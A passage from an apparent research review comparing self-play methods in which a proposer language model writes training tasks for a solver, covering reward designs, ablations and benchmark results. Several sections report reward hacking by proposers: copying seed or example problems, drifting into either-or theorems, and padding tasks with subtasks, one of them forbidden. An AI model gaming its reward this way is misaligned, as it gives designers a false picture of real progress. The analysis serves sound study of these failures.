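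This failure occurred because the reference consisted of a single problem that the solver could already prove, while the designers wanted progress on other theorems. An inaccurate estimate of progress wasn't the cause, since practicing a problem is one of the best ways to get better at it. The proposer in SOAR has the same incentive to copy. In early experiments, Sundaram and colleagues found that a proposer often copied example questions included in its prompt, so they removed the examples.

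The repair multiplies the cosine by a novelty factor:

reward = cos(g, g_ref) × (1 − J),

where J is the token overlap between the proposal and its seed. An exact copy has J = 1 and earns nothing. A renamed copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 earns 0.095, while a less similar theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.3 earns 0.28.

With this factor, near-copies stayed below 0.5% of eligible proposals from iteration 60 until the run ended at iteration 150. At iteration 40, only 1.0% were pure renamings. But the factor compares only wording, so a proposer could restate the same theorem in different terms, which would keep the overlap low and might keep the cosine high. The published checks would probably miss such restatements because they also compare tokens.

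After 150 iterations, the solver had proved 2,031 targets with the repaired reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. With the repaired reward, it reached 2,010 in only 93 iterations, which took 2,787 GPU-hours instead of 4,652, or 40% fewer. New proofs come slowly late in training, so a lead of a few targets can correspond to many iterations.

Each method had only one run, and the saving could change considerably if they were repeated. Over iterations 15 to 115, the repaired reward led the difficulty reward by an average of 13.6 targets. Novelty alone was 7.9 behind, so rewarding proposals just for differing from their seeds doesn't explain the lead. The cosine alone was 3.1 ahead despite all the copying. This could mean that copies did little harm over that period, or that differences of this size are mostly chance.

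### A coach that shares in the player's progress

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CPMöbius*, present the proposer and solver as a coach and a player who cooperate. In each step, the coach writes 16 mathematics questions and the player answers each one 16 times. A filter keeps only questions on which 20–80% of the answers agree with the majority-vote label. The player trains on the questions and then takes a fixed outside test, made up of problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. The coach's reward for question i is

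Rᵢ = (share of answers that agree) × (change in the player's test accuracy).

The change in accuracy is the same for all 16 questions, so it can't show which of them helped. Their rewards differ only according to agreement. If accuracy rises by one percentage point, a question with 80% agreement earns 0.008 and one with 20% earns 0.002. If accuracy falls by a point, they lose those amounts. A coach whose player is improving on average therefore has a mild incentive to write easier questions, up to the filter's limit.

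The questions didn't get easier in practice. Agreement fell during training for two of the four player models and stayed in a moderate range for the other two. The incentive may have been too weak to matter, because players improve so little in a single step. One 1.5-billion-parameter player gained 4.8 points on AMC. If that run lasted the maximum of 1,000 steps, the average gain was about 0.005 points per step, which would be very hard to distinguish from noise.

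CPMöbius nevertheless improved all four players. The 1.5-billion-parameter player's average over six benchmarks rose from 23.3 to 28.8, compared with 27.1 for R-Zero. The 7-billion-parameter player's average rose from 35.8 to 40.7, compared with 36.9 for R-Zero. After 60 steps, the length of R-Zero's training, the two methods were within 0.2 points on both players, so CPMöbius's advantage on these players came from training for longer.

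In tests on the smaller model, the result depended heavily on the rest of the system. The average was 25.3 when the coach's weights stayed fixed and 24.9 without the filter. Before the loop begins, the coach trains on 4,000 examples from an outside dataset. Without that preparation, the average was 23.7, barely above the untrained player's. Li and colleagues call the method data-free, but they apply the term only to the steps after this preparation.

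### Who chooses the reference problems

PowerPlay has no reference problems beyond the tasks it invented earlier, so nothing directs it toward skills people need. Schmidhuber acknowledges that its tasks might not help with problems posed from outside and could even slow the search for their solutions. The later systems all depend on a choice of reference problems.

| System | Reference for measuring progress | Can the proposer see it? |
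|---|---|---|
| SOAR | 359 MATH or 714 HARP problems with answers | No |
| CompassPlay, coding | 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions | No |
| CompassPlay, Lean | The solver's own proof of one target | It sees the target |
| CPMöbius | AMC problems with answers | No |

A useful task earns no reward if the skill it teaches is missing from the reference. If the reference contained only geometry, the learnable task of tracing a loop might earn nothing. But gains can still be broad when the reference is narrow. When Li and colleagues used the Minerva benchmark as the reference for their 7-billion-parameter player, its average on the other five benchmarks rose from 36.0 to 41.2, while its Minerva score fell from 34.6 to 33.5. With AMC as the reference, the Minerva score rose to 44.9. If the reward had steered the coach effectively, using Minerva as the reference should have helped the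 Minerva score. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from other parts of the training.

How a system measures progress can also change what the reward encourages. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) studies language models trained as tutors, with another language model as the student. It argues that learning gain is the right objective but isn't enough, because the measurement determines whether the tutor gets more reward for teaching or for telling the student the answer. A proposer that copies a reference problem is doing something similar to telling the answer. The paper also warns that a tutor trained with one fixed student may adapt to that student's mistakes.

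Training directly on SOAR's reference problems barely worked, because the solver almost never got them right. Quadrupling the number of attempts per problem raised the MATH result only from 9.6% to 12.4%. CompassPlay's coding reference has 32 problems, which are very few to train on but enough to indicate a direction for training. When plenty of suitable human-written problems exist, there is less reason to generate any. In the SOAR experiments, training on 128 ordinary MATH problems worked at least as well as training on 128 generated ones on all three test sets.

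The reference problems also have to suit the solver's current ability. Li and colleagues chose AMC because the solver would soon get nearly everything right on an easier test, leaving no progress to reward, while a much harder one would give a sparse and noisy signal. The right difficulty rises as the solver improves, so in a long training run someone would have to keep replacing the problems with harder ones.

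## What training the proposer adds

The rewards in the earlier sections are for training the proposer, but a designer could instead prompt a language model for problems, filter the results and train only the solver. A proposer without a reward can't learn to exploit one, so training the proposer has to help the solver enough to justify that risk. Several groups have tested whether it helps by running the same system with and without updates to the proposer.

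### One network for both roles

Zhao and colleagues ran the Absolute Zero Reasoner on a 7-billion-parameter base model without training it in the proposer role. The model's average score on coding and mathematics was 39.8 before training, 45.4 after training in the solver role alone and 46.8 after training in both roles. Solver training alone gave four fifths of the gain. Most of the remaining 1.4 points came from mathematics. The comparison uses one score for each version, and a single extra correct answer on one of the AIME exams would raise the overall average by about 0.3 points.

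Other parts of the system mattered more than proposer training. Removing past tasks from the proposer's prompt lowered the score by 3.0 points, as did dropping the induction tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that proposer training "may not be the most critical factor" for now. They suspect that training the same weights to both propose and solve tasks causes some interference.

*CompassPlay* repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter coding model, training for 200 steps.

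| Version | Three coding benchmarks | Five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver updates only (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Both roles, Absolute Zero reward (three runs) | 56.9% ± 0.7 | 47.7% ± 1.1 |

In coding, proposer training added 1.9 points, more than twice the standard deviation of the three runs. The benefit is probably real, but a second solver-only run could easily shrink it. In mathematics, the averages were nearly tied and proposer training gave no benefit, although the solver-only run was 5.4 points ahead on MATH500 and 6.2 behind on AMC23. Training the proposer with CompassPlay's gradient-alignment reward beat the solver-only run by 3.4 points in coding and 2.3 in mathematics, so the benefit may depend on having a better reward than the success rate.

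The proposer and solver share weights, so the "untrained" proposer in both experiments still changed as the solver learned. The experiments therefore measure what rewarding proposals adds, but they can't show what would happen if the proposer stayed fixed.

They also overstate how much computation solver-only training needs. CompassPlay's solver-only run took 70 GPU-hours and the run with both roles took 71, but the solver-only run still measured the success rate of every proposal, which only the proposer's reward requires. That measurement took 44% of each step in the full run. Without it, a solver-only run could fit in nearly 1.8 times as many steps for the same computation, which might close the gap in coding. The measurement takes a lot of computation in other systems too. When Wolf and colleagues trained a task generator on live results from a solver, 30 steps took 53,664 attempts by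 the solver.

### Separate networks

Freezing the proposer is a cleaner test when its weights are separate from the solver's. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* ran this test with six models. The proposer reads a passage of mathematical text and writes a question with an answer. If the solver's rate of agreement with that answer, s, is above 20% and the question isn't too similar to recent ones, the proposer's reward is 1.1 − s plus a small bonus for variety. The table shows the solver's average score on six mathematics benchmarks. The first row was measured after brief preparation on formatted examples, which every version received.

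| | 0.5B | 0.6B | 1.5B | 1.7B | 3B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 6.0 | 14.1 | 19.2 | 24.6 | 22.2 | 41.5 |
| Frozen proposer | 9.1 | 21.6 | 24.0 | 36.1 | 32.7 | 46.8 |
| Trained proposer | 12.1 | 22.6 | 26.8 | 38.3 | 33.8 | 51.2 |

The trained proposer did better than the frozen one with every model, by 2.4 points on average. The scores average six sampled answers per question, which doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs, but better results in all six comparisons would be unlikely if training the proposer made no difference. Still, with a frozen proposer, the solver achieved between half and nine tenths of the gain it made with a trained one.

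In a further test with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the solver scored 34.7 when the proposer was trained without the bonus for variety, compared with 36.1 when the proposer was frozen. Training the proposer with this slightly worse reward therefore hurt the solver. In another test with the same model, one network played both roles and scored 35.1. Giving each role its own weights thus added 3.2 points, while training the proposer added 2.2.

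Some of the benefit may come from more accurate answer keys rather than from the difficulty of the problems. The proposer in this system also writes the answers, and the share that a stronger model confirmed rose from 50% to 59% over 200 steps. The Absolute Zero Reasoner can't benefit this way on output-prediction tasks, because a Python interpreter supplies the answers.

Training the proposer also helped in two recent systems for other kinds of task. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with a changing set of skills to guide the proposer. Freezing the proposer lowered the score by 2.1 points. Freezing both the proposer and the copy of the solver that measures difficulty lowered it by 3.2, presumably because an outdated solver is a poor measure of which tasks are hard. Self-play without the skills lowered it by 2.6 points, slightly more than freezing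 the proposer alone. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) covers optimization problems. Leaving the proposer untrained lowered accuracy there too, but leaving the solver untrained or simplifying its reward lowered it the most.

### When a fixed supply runs out

The usual argument for training the proposer is that a solver will eventually master everything a fixed proposer can write. Bailey and colleagues observed this in their Lean experiments, which used separate 7-billion-parameter networks for the proposer and solver and ran for about 200 rounds. Their frozen proposer read an unsolved target theorem before writing each problem. It supplied plenty of useful problems at first, but the number of problems the solver could train on fell steadily. Some of the fall could be due to the shrinking list of unsolved targets, since the proposer writes only for those. But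 the trained proposers had the same limit, and their solvers had fewer targets left.

The solver with the frozen proposer proved more targets than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, but fewer than the solvers with trained proposers. It even proved fewer than the solver whose proposer was trained without a guide model, although that proposer had visibly learned to exploit its reward and drifted into either-or theorems.

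The proposer's input mattered more than its training. The frozen proposer with the targets in its input was more useful than the trained one without them. These are single runs, but the order agrees with the Absolute Zero experiment, where removing the past tasks from the prompt lowered performance twice as much as leaving the proposer untrained.

A fixed generator can also work very well. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write Lean proofs from about 80 million problems, which a language model had translated from a million human-written ones. When AlphaProof can't prove a difficult theorem by searching, it trains on a large set of variants, such as simpler or more general versions. Another language model writes these variants and doesn't learn from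 the results. On two sets of competition problems, this extra training raised the share of problems solved by 15 percentage points over a search lasting 12 TPU-hours per problem (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the competition.

The 15 points don't measure the value of the variants alone, because the extra training used hundreds of times as much computation as the search. Hubert and colleagues also didn't compare their generator with a trained one. But their design suggests why a fixed supply of variants can be enough. Each target gets its own variants, and the proof network only needs to learn enough from them to prove that target, so it may succeed before they run out. By contrast, Bailey and colleagues' frozen proposer had to keep writing useful problems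 for the same targets for 200 rounds.

### Tasks that take many steps

Most of these experiments use short problems with a single answer. *Explorer-Zero* tests self-play on longer tasks in three simulated environments. ALFWorld is a household described in text, ScienceWorld is a house where the agent can do simple experiments, and AppWorld is a set of phone and web applications that the agent operates by writing code. The proposer explores the environment, chooses a task and carries it out. It can mark subtasks along the way, such as cooling a plate before putting it in a cabinet. The system checks the solver's attempts against the states the proposer reached at these points and at the end of the task.

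The solver's reward is 1 if it completes the task and otherwise the fraction of subtasks it completed, so a group of failed attempts can still produce an update. This matters for hard tasks because a solver that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in a group 85% of the time.

The proposer's reward for a valid task is

1 − |2s − 1| + 0.3K + 0.3A,

where K is the number of distinct subtasks and A is the number of different kinds of action it used. The first part is the straight-line reward that peaks at a success rate of one half. The second could encourage padding. If two tasks use the same kinds of action, a trivial one with four subtasks earns 0.2 more than one with the ideal success rate and no subtasks. The average number of subtasks did rise during training, from about 0.8 to 2.3. The researchers checked for padding in AppWorld and found that a larger share of the proposer's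 steps contributed to the final task when it earned credit for subtasks. Still, in one of their published examples the proposer declared logging in as a subtask, which its instructions forbid, and the filter let it through.

The comparison systems include *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), in which a challenger also explores with tools before writing a task and a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. The solver trains on these tasks while the challenger stays frozen. For another comparison, Explorer-Zero adapts R-Zero, which trains its proposer, by treating the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct. The table shows success rates in the two environments that used the same test for all the versions.

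| Training | ScienceWorld, 4B model | AppWorld, 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero, trained proposer | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Self-Challenging Agents, frozen proposer | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero, proposer writes tasks without exploring | 4.8% | 29.5% |
| Explorer-Zero, proposer explores, no subtasks | 24.7% | 45.8% |
| Explorer-Zero, complete | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | 49.6% | 62.7% |

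Letting the proposer explore added 16 to 20 points, and subtasks added another 14 to 18. But the version that doesn't explore also has a different answer key, the most common final state, and adding subtasks also changes the rewards of both roles. The adapted R-Zero helps separate the effect of exploration from that of the answer key, because its proposer explores but its answer key comes from the solver's attempts. It scored about the same as the exploring version without subtasks, so exploration probably accounts for most of the first improvement in these two environments. ALFWorld may be different, because R-Zero reached only 24.3% there, while both reduced versions of Explorer-Zero scored above 59%, though on a different set of test rooms.

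None of these experiments isolates the effect of training the proposer, because no run froze the proposer that explores. The complete Explorer-Zero system beat Self-Challenging Agents, which uses a frozen proposer, by 7 to 8 points in the table and by 19 in ALFWorld. Without subtasks, it trailed by 11 points in ScienceWorld and 6 in AppWorld. Its lead therefore depends on the subtasks, which a frozen proposer could also be prompted to mark.

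Training raised the share of the proposer's AppWorld tasks that passed the filter from about 45% to 80%. A designer with a frozen proposer could get as many valid tasks by generating 1.8 times as many in total. This might take less time than training, since each proposer update took about 500 seconds and each solver update about 200. Besides producing more valid tasks, though, the trained proposer came to write tasks with longer chains of dependent steps.

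The runs were short, with 100 solver updates in ScienceWorld and ALFWorld and 200 in AppWorld. The published error ranges come from repeating the test four times, not from repeating the training.

### What changes inside the model

Chae and colleagues studied how the Absolute Zero Reasoner's training affects models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They gave each model many attempts at coding and mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of k attempts was right. The trained models did better than the original models when k was small and slightly worse when k was large, though the difference at large k wasn't statistically significant. Self-play seems mainly to have made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find occasionally.

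Chae and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that self-play can't get beyond the base model, because training can't raise the probability of a solution that the base model would never produce. Taken literally, this rules out very little, since a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. In practice, the limit depends on how rare a solution can be and still turn up during training, and good intermediate problems could help training find rarer ones. This may have happened in Lean, where Bailey and colleagues' system proved some targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never did.

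Self-play left about 46% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights unchanged, fewer than ordinary reinforcement learning did and more than training on worked examples did. The comparison used publicly released models that differ in their data and length of training, so something other than self-play could explain the result.

Entropy fell during self-play in both models, but in the 3-billion-parameter model it fell more slowly when the proposer was not updated. Chae and colleagues suggest that updating both roles puts twice the pressure on the same weights. If so, training the proposer in a shared network removes some of the variety the solver needs to explore. They still call the proposer "the critical component for improvement". Their experiments don't establish this, because the paper reports no accuracy for the version without proposer updates, and changing the proposer's reward made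 little difference.

### Plateaus and short runs

Training the proposer doesn't prevent plateaus. On tasks like those it trained on, the 3-billion-parameter Absolute Zero Reasoner stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions kept improving. The 1.7-billion-parameter solver in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* rose from 45% to about 63% on MATH500 in 120 steps, then stayed between 61% and 67% for the rest of the run. Its published score of 66.7% is its peak, reached at step 360. In AppWorld, Explorer-Zero without subtasks improved little after the first 60 steps, and the version without exploration lost much of its early gain. Only the complete system was still improving at the end.

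These plateaus probably have several causes. Bailey and colleagues' frozen proposer ran out of useful problems, which a trained proposer should avoid. Explorer-Zero's plateau disappeared once failed attempts received partial credit, which suggests that the solver had been getting too little feedback on hard tasks. A designer who sees the solver stop improving therefore can't assume that a better proposer would help.

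The length of a run also affects how trained and frozen proposers compare. If the main benefit of training the proposer is a continued supply of new problems, that benefit should be small at first and grow as the solver uses up the problems a frozen proposer can write. Experiments of 100 or 200 steps would then underestimate it. They would also underestimate the risk of training the proposer, since the drift toward either-or theorems took a long run to appear.
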